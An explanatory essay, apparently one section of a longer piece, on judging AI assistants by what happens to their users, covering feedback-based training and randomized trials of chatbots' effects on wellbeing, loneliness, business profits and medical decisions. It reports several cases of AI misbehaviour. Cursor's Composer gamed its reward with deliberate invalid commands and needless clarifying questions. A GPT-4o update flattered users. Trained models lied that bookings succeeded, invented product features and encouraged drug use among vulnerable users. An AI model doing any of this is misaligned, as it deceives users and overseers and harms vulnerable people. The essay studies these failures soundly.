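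This is a serious objection to the preference comparisons in Liu and colleagues' study, and perhaps to the WildBench scores, which also came from a model judge. But it doesn't settle whether training on complaints makes models more helpful, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues only had models revise single answers and didn't train them. Their results are also less reliable for real complaints than for planted mistakes. People who checked whether an answer had fixed the problem agreed well with the scoring model on planted mistakes (a kappa of 0.81) but poorly on real complaints (0.24).

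A problem counted as fixed if the new answer did what the complaint asked. The planted mistakes were real, so the complaints about them were correct by design. But a real tenant who owes money may complain that the assistant is wrong to say so, and an answer that gives in to her would count as a success.

### Training on what users keep

Coding tools can use a stronger signal, which is whether the programmer keeps the code. Cursor, a code editor, has a feature called Tab that suggests the programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how it learns from people accepting or ignoring the suggestions. In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

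0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25,

so the model does best by staying silent unless it has at least a 25% chance of acceptance. After this training, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Taken as relative changes, these figures imply that the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The gain was mainly that programmers had fewer useless suggestions to ignore, which is a real benefit but different from getting more useful ones.

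Whether users keep a suggestion is a more demanding test than whether they accept it, which takes a second. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports a 20% increase in "accepted and retained characters" for its coding assistant. Cursor also trains Composer, a model that carries out larger programming jobs, on how users respond to its work. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues' *Improving Composer through real-time RL* describes how the company collects these responses, updates the model, tests it and releases the new version in about five hours. In a comparison with real users, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often after such training, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

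Composer also learned to earn reward without helping. Cursor at first threw out any example in which the model had issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue one deliberately when it was likely to fail at a task. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. A rater who saw one of those questions might well have thought it considerate, but Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer and fewer edits and changed the reward.

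Jackson and colleagues argue that bad output is less likely to get past real users than past a simulated test, because users are trying to get something done. This is probably true when the output is code that doesn't run. But users respond to Composer within about an hour, and a bug may take weeks to appear.

Users of one chatbot could react to its messages with a "love" emoji. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports that people often used the emoji as a farewell, so a model trained to elicit it said "bye" more often. The share of messages containing the word rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in some conversations the model said goodbye at every turn. Although the users' reactions were sincere, training on them rewarded goodbyes rather than the help that came before.

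### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used every week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began withdrawing the update the next day.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. In a second explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it said the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, along with changes to the model's memory and the freshness of its data. OpenAI believed that these changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. It added that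 users' feedback can favour agreeable answers, which had probably made the problem worse.

These accounts fit the tenant example well, but they don't show how much of the flattery came from the thumbs data. OpenAI had changed several things at once and called its diagnosis an early assessment. It still considered the ratings useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

Before release, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs ratings, their choices between answers and how much they used it. The results were good, but some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong decision. Because thumbs ratings had helped train the model, good thumbs ratings in the test were weak evidence that the training had gone well. The company needed a check that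 the training hadn't used. It had no test for flattery at the time, and promised to add one.

### Learning whom to flatter

The GPT-4o update flattered people indiscriminately, so the problem was obvious within days. A few months earlier, Williams and colleagues had shown that training on users' feedback could produce a problem that was harder to spot. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small model already trained to be safe, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users played by other language models.

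In one setting, the assistant tries to book a ticket and gets an error that the user can't see. Users gave bad ratings when it admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to talk them out of the trip. In another, users described a temptation such as taking drugs, and some rewarded the assistant for encouraging them. Within a few rounds of training, the assistant learned to encourage them.

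The researchers then changed the second setting so that only 2% of users rewarded such encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and encouraged them, while it gave everyone else sensible advice. A hypothetical example shows why training produces this behaviour. Suppose honest advice earns a thumbs-up from 80% of ordinary users and 30% of vulnerable ones, while encouragement earns one from 10% of ordinary users and 90% of vulnerable ones. A model that can distinguish the two groups then gets the most approval by encouraging vulnerable users and giving ordinary users honest advice.

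| What the model does | Average thumbs-up |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone honest advice | 79.0% |
| Encourages everyone | 11.6% |
| Encourages only the vulnerable 2% | 80.2% |

Targeting the vulnerable users raises the average by just over one point, so a company that tracked only the average would see a small improvement.

Standard tests for flattery and toxicity detected little of the change. Mixing safety examples into the training improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues also used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, the assistant then stopped lying but learned to steer people away from booking instead.

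The users were all simulated, and the researchers designed the vulnerable ones to reward harmful advice. The model was also small and is now old. The study therefore shows that this can happen if even a small minority of users reward harmful answers, but not how often it happens in practice. Such a minority is plausible, since Claude users gave above-average thumbs ratings to conversations in which they seemed to have adopted false beliefs.

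A rater who doesn't know the tenant's circumstances gives a less accurate score. The advantage of using raters is that the model usually has no information about them, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. When the tenant does the rating herself, the model can use everything she has told it about her fears to win her approval.

### Judging with simulated hindsight

One fix is to ask for the verdict after the user has seen what happened. Because waiting is slow and some consequences are harmful, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, proposed simulating the consequences instead. Someone asks the assistant for advice and makes a decision. A language model then predicts the outcome, and the evaluator sees this prediction before giving a verdict. The developer trains the assistant on those verdicts in the usual way.

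A user's immediate verdict depends on what they expect to happen, and the answer itself can shape that expectation. A tenant who has just read that she has a strong case expects to win, so she rates the answer highly. If a separate model predicts the landlord's reaction without reading the assistant's reassurances, the assistant gains nothing by raising her hopes.

Liang and colleagues tested the idea mainly on an imaginary shop. A customer needs, say, a television with 8K resolution, and only the assistant can see what each television offers. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying the wrong product scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the cheapest suitable price divided by the price paid, so paying $1,000 when $800 would have been enough scores 0.8. During training, a larger language model played the customer, predicted the consequences and gave the verdicts. Training an assistant on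 immediate verdicts improved its ratings, but the customers' average score fell below zero because the assistant learned to claim that products had features they lacked.

The researchers then had 200 people each use one of two trained assistants. Participants rated the assistant after deciding whether to buy. Those who bought something then learned whether it met their needs, and everyone rated the assistant again.

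| | Trained on immediate verdicts | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score for the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants' initial ratings hardly differ, so a trial based on immediate reactions, like OpenAI's, could not have detected a difference between them. Yet people who used the first assistant did worse on average than if they had bought nothing.

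This is good evidence that immediate verdicts can teach a model to mislead people, and that better-informed verdicts can prevent it. But hindsight was unusually easy to provide in the shop. The researchers had a table of every product's features, so they could look up whether a television had 8K resolution. They had also assigned the participants their needs, so the study did not cover problems that buyers notice only later, such as a television being too big for the room.

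No such table exists for a tenant's dispute. Liang and colleagues point out that an assistant has no incentive to distort the simulation, even if the simulation contains mistakes, because its answers can't influence those mistakes. But training can still reward an answer because of them. In the earlier example, the candid answer helped 80% of tenants and the confident one 60%. If the simulator wrongly predicts that landlords usually back down when they get a bold letter, it may put the confident answer at 85%, and training with hindsight will then favour the same bad letter that the thumbs ratings did. Liang and colleagues also warn that a simple simulation may not capture longer, more complicated chains of events.

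### Tracing a result back to an answer

Real consequences don't depend on a simulator, but they take time to appear. If the tenant reports after six weeks that she has kept her flat, a company that updates its model every five hours, as Cursor can, will have made about 200 updates since the model advised her. Cursor's engineers work hard to train each version on its own recent conversations, because reactions to an older version are a poor guide to how the current one should change.

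It is also hard to tell which answer, if any, helped the tenant keep her flat. Over those six weeks she may have asked the assistant a dozen questions, shown the letter to her brother and found extra work, and the landlord may have been bluffing. Her message "gentler, please" obviously refers to the letter on her screen, but "I kept the flat" could refer to any of the twelve answers or to none. The company could still run Kleine Buening and colleagues' method on that message to see which words in the old answers become more or less likely. But the result would mostly reflect the model's existing assumptions about how tenancy disputes work, which are what the company wanted to test.

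The simplest approach is to reward all twelve answers equally and hope that luck averages out over many tenants, but some errors won't. Tenants in the worst trouble probably ask the most questions and get the longest answers, and they are also the most likely to be evicted. A model trained on these results could learn that long, careful answers cause evictions.

A company can avoid this by choosing at random which version of an answer each tenant gets. The smaller the difference in results between versions, the more tenants it needs. To detect a difference like the one between the candid and the confident letter (80% against 60%), it would need to hear back from about 80 tenants for each version. For a difference of two percentage points, which is more typical of a small change to an assistant, it would need about 8,000 for each. Testing at that scale is feasible for a few important choices,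 such as whether to encourage tenants to dispute a debt, but not for every sentence the assistant writes. A shortcut would be to find early signs that predict the later results.

Coding tools largely avoid the tracing problem because an edit is made at a known place in a file, so anyone can check later whether it is still there. The tenant's letter also leaves some trace, and asking her whether she sent it would at least rule out drafts that made no difference.

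Training can also teach an assistant to inflate delayed verdicts. If it ends every letter with "without this, you would probably have lost your home", users may give it more credit six weeks later, whether or not the claim was true. Rewarding the outcome itself would remove that incentive, but an assistant rewarded whenever a tenant keeps her flat may learn to talk people into staying in homes they can't afford.

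## What happens to users in the weeks and months after

People struggling with a breakup can talk to overit, a chatbot that picks out a painful belief such as "I'm not good enough" and spends about 20 minutes helping them question it. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné, 2026) found that 85% of its users were less distressed a week later. But so were 69% of a comparison group that only filled in surveys, because most people get over breakups anyway. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the chatbot accounts for only the difference of 16 percentage points.

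### How a trial isolates benefit

Menzel and colleagues randomly chose which of their 254 participants got the chatbot. If people had chosen for themselves, those who picked the chatbot might have been more upset than the rest, or more determined to move on. Random assignment tends to even out such differences between the groups, including ones nobody thought to measure.

The researchers also measured everyone's distress before the chatbot sessions. This baseline shows whether the groups really did start out alike (they averaged 35 and 36 points on a distress questionnaire) and makes the estimate more precise. A common analysis fits this equation to the answers:

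later score = *a* + *b* × (1 if assigned to the chatbot, 0 if not) + *c* × baseline score.

Here *b* is the estimated effect of the chatbot on people who started out equally distressed.

What "without the help" means depends on the comparison group. In this trial that group filled in surveys, which is close to doing nothing, so the trial can't separate the effect of the chatbot's skill from the effect of spending 20 minutes thinking about the breakup, or of expecting an app to help. Someone who would otherwise do nothing may not care which of these caused any benefit. A developer who wants to know whether the conversation itself works would need a comparison group that spent the same 20 minutes on something else, such as writing a diary.

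The length of the follow-up matters too. After a week, distress had fallen by 9.2 points among chatbot users and 3.7 points in the comparison group. After about a month, it had fallen by 9.8 and 7.3 points. The chatbot users had barely improved after the first week while the comparison group kept improving, so much of the benefit seems to have been a faster recovery. That is still worth having, but a trial that stopped after a week would have found about twice the benefit that remained after a month.

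Researchers then have to decide whose results to count. Suppose a company offers an assistant to 1,000 randomly chosen tenants and offers nothing to another 1,000, and the assistant doesn't help anyone keep their flat. Each group contains 600 organised tenants, 80% of whom keep their flats, and 400 disorganised tenants, 50% of whom keep theirs. Overall, 68% of each group keep their flats. If only the organised tenants use the assistant and the company counts only users, it will report that 80% of them kept their flats, compared with 68% of the group offered nothing, an apparent gain of 12 points.

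The solution is intention-to-treat analysis, which compares everyone assigned to one group with everyone assigned to the other, whether or not they used the assistant. This makes real benefits look smaller. If an assistant raises the chance of keeping a flat by 10 points for the 600 tenants out of 1,000 who use it, the average gain across the whole group is only 6 points. A company deciding whether to offer the assistant needs the 6-point figure. It can recover the 10-point gain among users by dividing by the share who used the assistant (6 ÷ 0.6), provided the offer had no effect on tenants who didn't use it.

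Attrition, the loss of participants between the first and later rounds of a study, can make randomly assigned groups no longer comparable. Suppose the assistant is useless again and 70% of the 1,000 tenants in each group keep their flats. In the comparison group, 80% of tenants answer the final survey, whether or not they kept their flats. In the assistant group, 80% of those who kept their flats answer, but only 50% of those who lost them, because the rest are too angry to reply. The company then hears from 710 people in the assistant group, and 560 of them, or 79%, kept their flats. The figure for the comparison group is 70%, so the useless assistant appears to have produced a gain of nine points.

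One way to deal with this, known as Lee bounds, is to drop people from the group with the higher response rate until the two rates match. Researchers do this twice, once dropping the people with the worst results and once dropping those with the best. In this example they would drop 90 people from the comparison group. If they drop 90 who lost their flats, 79% of those remaining kept theirs, and the assistant's gain disappears. If they drop 90 who kept their flats, 66% of those remaining kept theirs, and the gain is 13 points. The company can say only that the gain is between 0 and 13 points, and even this assumes that being in the assistant group never made anyone more likely to answer.

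A third of the people in the breakup trial didn't answer after a week, though the share was similar in both groups. For the one-month survey, Menzel and colleagues invited only people who had finished the first day's session and survey, so those results don't cover everyone assigned.

### A trial of personal advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which researchers tested what happens after people ask an assistant for personal advice. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, ran the trial with 2,302 adults chosen to be representative of the UK population. Participants answered questions about their mood and well-being and chose to focus on health, careers or relationships. They then talked for 20 minutes with a May 2024 version of GPT-4o.

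The researchers randomly divided participants into nine groups. In eight of them, GPT-4o discussed a problem in the area the participant had chosen. These groups differed in whether the model's instructions stressed safety, whether the instructions asked for actionable advice, and whether the model had personal details about the participant. The ninth group chatted with the same model about hobbies and interests. Participants repeated the mood and well-being questions straight after the conversation, and about 95% returned to answer them again two to three weeks later, with similar return rates across the groups.

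Without the hobby group, the results would have looked like a success. About 76% of people in the advice groups said they had followed the advice, including 62% of those who rated their problem as very severe. People who had followed the advice rated its value about a point higher on a five-point scale than those who hadn't, and their well-being had improved more. But the hobby group showed much the same pattern:

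| | Advice groups | Hobby group |
|---|---|---|
| Said they had followed the advice | 75.6% | 59.5% |
| How much higher followers rated its value (five-point scale) | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| How much more followers' well-being improved (combined score) | 0.11 | 0.17 |

GPT-4o gave the hobby group about 0.4 suggestions per exchange without being told to, so the group had advice to follow. Someone who talks about running and then tries the route GPT-4o suggested may well feel better.

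The combined score drew on ten questionnaires about health, mood and well-being. At the follow-up, the hobby group scored only 0.02 higher than the advice groups, which was within the margin of error. People who got personal advice therefore felt no better than people who had chatted about hobbies, although those who followed advice felt better than those who didn't. Participants chose whether to follow the advice, so those who did may have been more motivated to change their lives in the first place, or more inclined to give the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

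A comparison group can also show that an assistant probably didn't cause a harm. In each group, roughly 6% to 8% of participants had noticeably worse symptoms of depression or anxiety at the follow-up than at the start. The rate was about the same whether people had received advice or talked about hobbies, so those who got worse after receiving advice would probably have got worse anyway. Without figures for the hobbies group, a journalist could have written that AI advice had harmed more than a hundred people.

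Straight after the conversation, the advice groups felt slightly worse than the hobby group, probably because a hobby is more fun to talk about than a failing marriage. The difference had gone by the follow-up two weeks later. A company that chose between the two kinds of conversation by how people felt at the end would have picked the hobby chat, even though its advantage didn't last.

The paper's full title includes the claim that AI advice "does not improve their well-being", which is accurate only in comparison with a friendly chat about hobbies. Every group had a conversation, so the trial can't show whether either kind was better than nothing, though Luettgau and colleagues report that the hobby group's well-being rose at first and then returned to roughly its starting level. Measuring general well-being can also miss the benefits of good advice. A man who gets a mole checked has benefited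 even if his mood is the same three weeks later. The researchers also arranged only single sessions and used a filter that blocked the few harmful replies, so someone who brings a real crisis to an assistant every night could fare better or worse.

When GPT-4o had access to personal details, 78% of people followed its advice, compared with 74% when it didn't. People who got personalized advice had slightly higher well-being at the follow-up than those who got impersonal advice, but no higher than the hobby group.

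### Five days with a chatbot that remembers

Many assistants now remember earlier conversations, which their developers hope makes them more helpful. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested this by having people talk to a chatbot on five consecutive days about topics such as setting boundaries or repairing a strained relationship. One version of the chatbot received summaries of the earlier sessions, another had a profile based on a long survey, and a third had no information about the person.

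Participants found the chatbot more competent and more useful as the days went by, and they felt closer to it. The ratings rose about as fast for the version that kept no memory from one day to the next. Without that comparison, a company that had given everyone the version with memory would probably have credited the memory for the rise.

The rise itself is harder to explain, because every group used a chatbot. People may have learned how to get more out of it, or enjoyed thinking about their relationships every day. The analysis covered only the 992 people who finished all five sessions and passed an attention check, out of 1,107 who completed the first. About one in ten dropped out, at similar rates in each group, and they likely include those who found the chatbot useless.

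Memory did seem to affect how much people disclosed. Based on a count of personal details in their messages, people who used the version with memory revealed more about themselves over time, and their disclosure grew faster than the others'. But when asked how much they had disclosed, both groups gave similar answers. This was one of several analyses that the researchers hadn't planned in advance, so it needs repeating. It suggests that users may not accurately report even what they themselves said in a conversation.

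By the end of the study, people who had used the chatbot with a memory or the one with no information about them were less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice than they had been at the start. Those whose chatbot had the survey profile did not become less comfortable asking friends and experts. The study ended on the fifth day, so it can't show whether people later asked their friends for advice less often.

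### Pleasant conversations and lonelier people

Talking to a chatbot can cheer people up straight away. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence*, Heffner, Qin and colleagues (2025) asked 334 people to talk to a chatbot about set topics and 193 to write about the same topics in a journal. The chatbot group was happier immediately afterwards, especially after discussing painful topics such as guilt or depression. The chatbot's messages were consistently more cheerful than people's own, and when the topic was sad, people's messages gradually became more cheerful too.

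That lift may not lead to lasting benefits. *Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* reports a two-week trial with 296 students in their first semester at university, a time when many are lonely. Students texted a supportive chatbot, texted another student picked at random, or kept a journal. According to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), the chatbot eased students' bad moods, but only those who texted another student were less lonely after two weeks. The chatbot had expressed more empathy than the human partners did. One of the researchers suggests that people also need the chance to give support, which a chatbot doesn't need.

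In the largest of these experiments, people assigned to talk to AI ended up lonelier than those who were not. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked a randomly chosen half of their French participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. The other half carried on as usual. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* that the study had 12,365 participants. By the end, the group assigned to talk to AI was also less satisfied with life and more depressed than the comparison group, ate more dinners alone, and spent less time with friends and family.

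Osmonbekov reports that the same people rated their AI conversations as pleasant, and more so than the comparison group did. An AI company that asked its users about the conversations would have received good ratings, even though the conversations left those users slightly worse off on average.

The researchers had foreseen this possibility. Fréget and colleagues' *Pre-Analysis Plan* (2026) listed ways daily conversations might help, such as giving people a structure for reflection, and ways they might hurt, such as encouraging people to brood. It also noted that people might demand more money to give up AI for a week even if AI had not improved their well-being. Economists often treat such a price as a measure of benefit, so a gap between the price and well-being would matter well beyond this trial.

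The plan also committed the researchers to comparing participants by the group they were assigned to, and to using Lee bounds to check how much dropout could have affected the results. They designed the trial to detect effects as small as about 0.06 standard deviations. If 100 people stood in order of how lonely they were, an effect of that size would move someone in the middle by only two or three places. A result from such a trial can be quite certain even when the effect is too small for any one person to notice.

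It is also unclear how much of the harm came from AI, because the comparison group didn't spend time each day going over their experiences and worries. Doing that in a diary might have made people gloomier too. Fréget told Osmonbekov that AI conversations may sometimes reinforce grievances or prolong brooding. That would fit other researchers' findings about flattery, but the trial didn't test this explanation.

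### Taking the assistant away

Many people already use AI every day, so researchers can also study its effects by removing it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, 2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Software on their computers blocked more than 30 assistants. Both groups had to give up AI, so the comparison is fairer than one with people who gave up nothing.

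During the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group. People in the 14-day group also met more people in person. These results are surprising because most participants used ChatGPT for work and other practical tasks, not for company. When the researchers asked the 14-day group how their social lives had changed, about 8% mentioned turning to people for things they would otherwise have asked AI. Asking a colleague about a spreadsheet can lead to having lunch together, which can't happen with an AI assistant. But 42% said that little or nothing had changed.

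Two weeks after the trial ended, the 14-day group was still less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.16 standard deviations. This result is less reliable because only 442 of the 625 participants answered the last survey, including 76% of the 14-day group but 66% of the one-day group. A difference that large is unlikely to be chance, so the people who answered in each group may no longer have been comparable.

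The trial also leaves out much of what people use an assistant for. Participants worked about as many hours without AI as with it, but they may have got less done. They had all agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, so the trial excluded anyone who felt they couldn't manage without it. A tenant with an eviction letter might gladly accept being slightly lonelier for two weeks in return for a good reply.

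### An app that helped, and a year with companions

Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, got better results with Flourish, an app whose chatbot checks on users' moods and suggests activities such as paying someone a compliment or going for a walk. They randomly assigned 486 students at three American institutions to get the app immediately or after six weeks, and included everyone assigned to the app in the analysis, however much they used it. Students with the app reported better moods, more resilience and a stronger sense of belonging than those still waiting. By the sixth week, their score for positive emotions was a third of a standard deviation higher.

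Loneliness fell in both groups as students settled in, but slightly faster among those with the app. Without a comparison group, the whole fall would have seemed to come from the app. In open-ended comments at the end, 58% of the app's users mentioned better general well-being.

There are reasons to be cautious. The app had no detectable effect on depression, anxiety or stress. The outcomes that improved more with the app over the six weeks had p-values between 0.01 and 0.04. The researchers tested 11 outcomes of this kind, and none of the results would be significant under the strictest correction for multiple tests. That correction is probably too harsh, since the outcomes overlap and nearly all moved in the right direction. Knowing they were still waiting may also have made students feel a little worse. Two of the authors work for the company that makes the app, and a third advises it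 and owns shares, although the authors without such ties led recruitment and data collection.

Some people use these products for much longer than six weeks. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, twice, about a year apart. At the second survey, people who used the chatbots more intensively or confided in them more tended to have lower well-being and spend less time with other people in person.

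This study did not assign people to use Character.AI heavily, and those who did may have been unhappy for other reasons. Heavy use at the first survey had no clear direct link to well-being a year later, which would have been better evidence that the chatbots did the damage. Low well-being was instead linked to heavy use at the second survey, when the researchers measured both at once. Someone who loses her friends during the year may become unhappy and turn to a chatbot as a result. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, describes another year-long study, in four English-speaking countries, in which the influence seemed to run both ways.

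Only 439 people, or 37%, answered Zhang and colleagues' second survey. The researchers used a statistical correction that estimates how those who answered differ from those who didn't, but it depends on assumptions about those who didn't. Users who had made new friends and forgotten about the chatbot might have ignored the survey, and so might those who were doing worst.

### Profits and medical decisions

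Well-being questionnaires still rely on how people say they feel, but for some kinds of help, researchers can measure other outcomes, such as income. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) studied 640 small business owners in Kenya. They gave a randomly chosen group access to an adviser built on GPT-4 and tracked revenues and profits over five months.

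On average, the adviser had no detectable effect, but it helped some owners and hurt others. Owners whose businesses were already doing well did just over 15% better with the adviser, while those who had been struggling did about 8% worse. If the two groups were the same size, these effects would average out to a gain of 3% or 4%, which is easy to miss when small firms' sales vary so much.

Otis and colleagues found that the two groups of owners had asked similar questions and received similar advice, but chose different suggestions and carried them out differently. A rater who read the conversations could not have told the groups apart, because the difference arose afterwards. A struggling owner might also have liked the advice as much as a successful one did, at least until seeing the business's accounts.

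A medical study led by Oxford researchers found a similar gap between good answers and good results. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK doctor-written descriptions of medical problems. One participant might play a student who gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three language models or whatever they would normally use at home, usually an internet search or their own knowledge.

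The models did very well when they got the full description and answered by themselves. Much of that performance was lost once a person was involved:

| | Cases with at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full description | 91% to 99% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 66% to 73% |
| Participant's final answer | Less than 34.5% |

People who used the models were less likely to name a relevant condition than people who used their usual methods. They were about equally likely to choose the right course of action, which matters more to a patient. Most participants in every group chose the wrong one.

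Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to find out why. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out important information. The models sometimes made mistakes too. Two people described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but one was correctly told to get emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Even when a model mentioned the right condition, it usually mentioned others as well, and participants were not very good at choosing between them.

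The researchers then replaced the participants with language models that played patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 61% of cases, far more often than real people did, and they did poorly on different cases. This is worrying for developers who use simulated users to train or test an assistant.

Nobody in this study was ill. Someone with an actual headache could describe it better than someone reading about one, but might also be too frightened to think clearly. The study had no follow-up, so it measured whether people made the decision that doctors recommended, not whether they recovered. But the doctors had agreed on the right course of action in advance, so the study didn't have to rely on participants' impressions of how much the model had helped.

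### Why the results differ

Differences in comparison groups may partly explain why one chatbot made students less lonely while others made French adults lonelier. Flourish and the breakup chatbot were compared with waiting lists and surveys, and people who get something new often expect to feel better. Luettgau and colleagues compared two conversations with the same model, so any such expectations should largely cancel out. The chatbot for new students was compared with another human being. If that trial had compared it only with a waiting list, the better moods might have been the main result.

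The French comparison group also carried on as usual, which makes the harm there harder to dismiss. People who expected the conversations to help would have reported better results, unless they had also heard that AI makes people lonely and let that shape their answers.

Some trials have no group that goes without AI. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a four-week trial with 981 people, comparing text and two kinds of voice across personal, non-personal and open-ended conversations. This design can show which way of using a chatbot is better for people, but not whether they would have been better off without one.

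The participants differ too. Many of the French participants would presumably not have chosen to confide in a chatbot every day, whereas Character.AI's users sought out its characters themselves. An experiment like the French one estimates a product's effect on people who are told to use it, and people who seek it out may need it more or be more vulnerable to it. The Kenyan trial shows how much one product's effects can differ even among people in the same line of work.

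The products are also very different. Flourish keeps encouraging students to connect with other people. The breakup chatbot's designers instructed it to identify a belief and challenge it, because they feared an ordinary model would simply agree with the user. The French participants used general tools that weren't designed to do either. This difference may be the most useful explanation for developers, because product design is the part they control. But none of these trials randomly assigned similar people to either an ordinary chatbot or a purpose-built one, so the explanation is still a guess.

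The results also depend on which outcome researchers choose. The students' chatbot improved mood but not loneliness, while giving up ChatGPT reduced loneliness but had no clear effect on mood. Flourish helped with positive emotions but not with depression. It therefore matters whether researchers named their main outcomes before they saw the data, as the French team did.

Finally, several of the models are old. The Kenyan adviser ran on GPT-4, and Bean and colleagues collected their medical data in the autumn of 2024. Results can change quickly as tools improve, as METR found with programmers. But newer models have not always brought users better results, since the French participants could choose from the tools available in 2026. In the medical study, GPT-4o working alone already named a relevant condition 95% of the time, so lack of knowledge was not the main problem. A newer model would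 have to be better at asking about symptoms the user forgot to mention and at making clear which of its suggestions to act on. Bean and colleagues think it is an open question whether higher scores on medical tests will bring those improvements.

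## What it would take to evaluate an assistant by its recipients

To find out whether an assistant helps tenants, an AI company would have to recruit people who have received a threatening letter from their landlord, give some of them different help from the rest, and ask all of them weeks later what happened. The size of the study depends mostly on how small an effect the company wants to detect and how many people stop answering.

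### People, money and time

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. With two equal groups, each group then needs about

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*²

people, where *d* is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Because the formula squares *d*, an effect a quarter of the size takes sixteen times as many people. If 70% of tenants would keep their flats without the assistant, the numbers look like this:

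| Effect (*d*) | Extra tenants who keep their flats | Final answers needed per group | Recruits per group if 95% answer | Recruits per group if 37% answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 9.2 in 100 | 390 | 410 | 1,060 |
| 0.05 | 2.3 in 100 | 6,300 | 6,600 | 17,000 |

The British trial of personal advice kept about 95% of its participants for two to three weeks, and the survey of Character.AI users kept 37% for a year. Recruiting 17,000 people makes up for the precision lost to dropout, but doesn't correct any bias that dropout causes.

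Asking about the outcome at the start as well as the end reduces the number of people a trial needs if the outcome is a score, such as well-being. When the two scores correlate at 0.6, the trial needs 36% fewer people. This doesn't help when the outcome is eviction, because every tenant still has a flat at the start.

Paying participants is cheap. At the rate Wu and colleagues paid in their privacy study, a 15-minute interview would cost about $3.20. Interviewing 13,200 people at the start and 95% of them again at the end would cost a little over $80,000, before the recruitment platform's fees. The trial for the larger effect would cost about $5,000.

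Finding the right people is harder. If one person in 500 on a survey panel had recently received an eviction letter, researchers would have to screen 6.6 million people to find 13,200. An AI company can look for them among its own users. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) classified about 639,000 conversations and found that roughly 6% were requests for advice on what to do in the user's own life, including legal problems. Outside researchers can't find recipients this way, so the company best placed to run the trial also has the most to gain from a good result.

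A trial of one model would also take more than four months, with two months of recruiting, six weeks of waiting and a month of analysis. By the time the results came out, most users would often have moved to another model. Claude Opus 4.5 was available in December 2025. By the end of April 2026, Anthropic had released versions 4.6 and 4.7, and in November Epoch AI was testing Claude Fable 5.2.

A company can partly avoid this by testing a policy instead of a model. Whether an assistant should encourage tenants to dispute a debt or to offer repayment depends on landlords and courts, which change more slowly than models. The answer would probably hold for the next version of the model, though a much better model might write disputes that win more often.

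### Predicting the long-term result from early signs

A company can also try to predict the long-term result without waiting for it. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measures into one prediction. The company first needs records of past tenants that include early measures *S*, such as whether they sent the letter, background facts *X*, such as the size of the debt, and the final result *Y*. From these it estimates the result to expect for each combination:

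μ(*s*, *x*) = average *Y* among past tenants with *S* = *s* and *X* = *x*.

This prediction is the surrogate index. The company then runs a short trial, collects the same early measures, and calculates

estimated long-term effect = average μ in the assistant group − average μ in the comparison group.

The main assumption is that the assistant affects tenants' results only through the early measures, so two tenants with the same early measures and background must have the same prospects, whether or not they used the assistant. The relationship between early measures and results must also be the same in the trial as in the past records.

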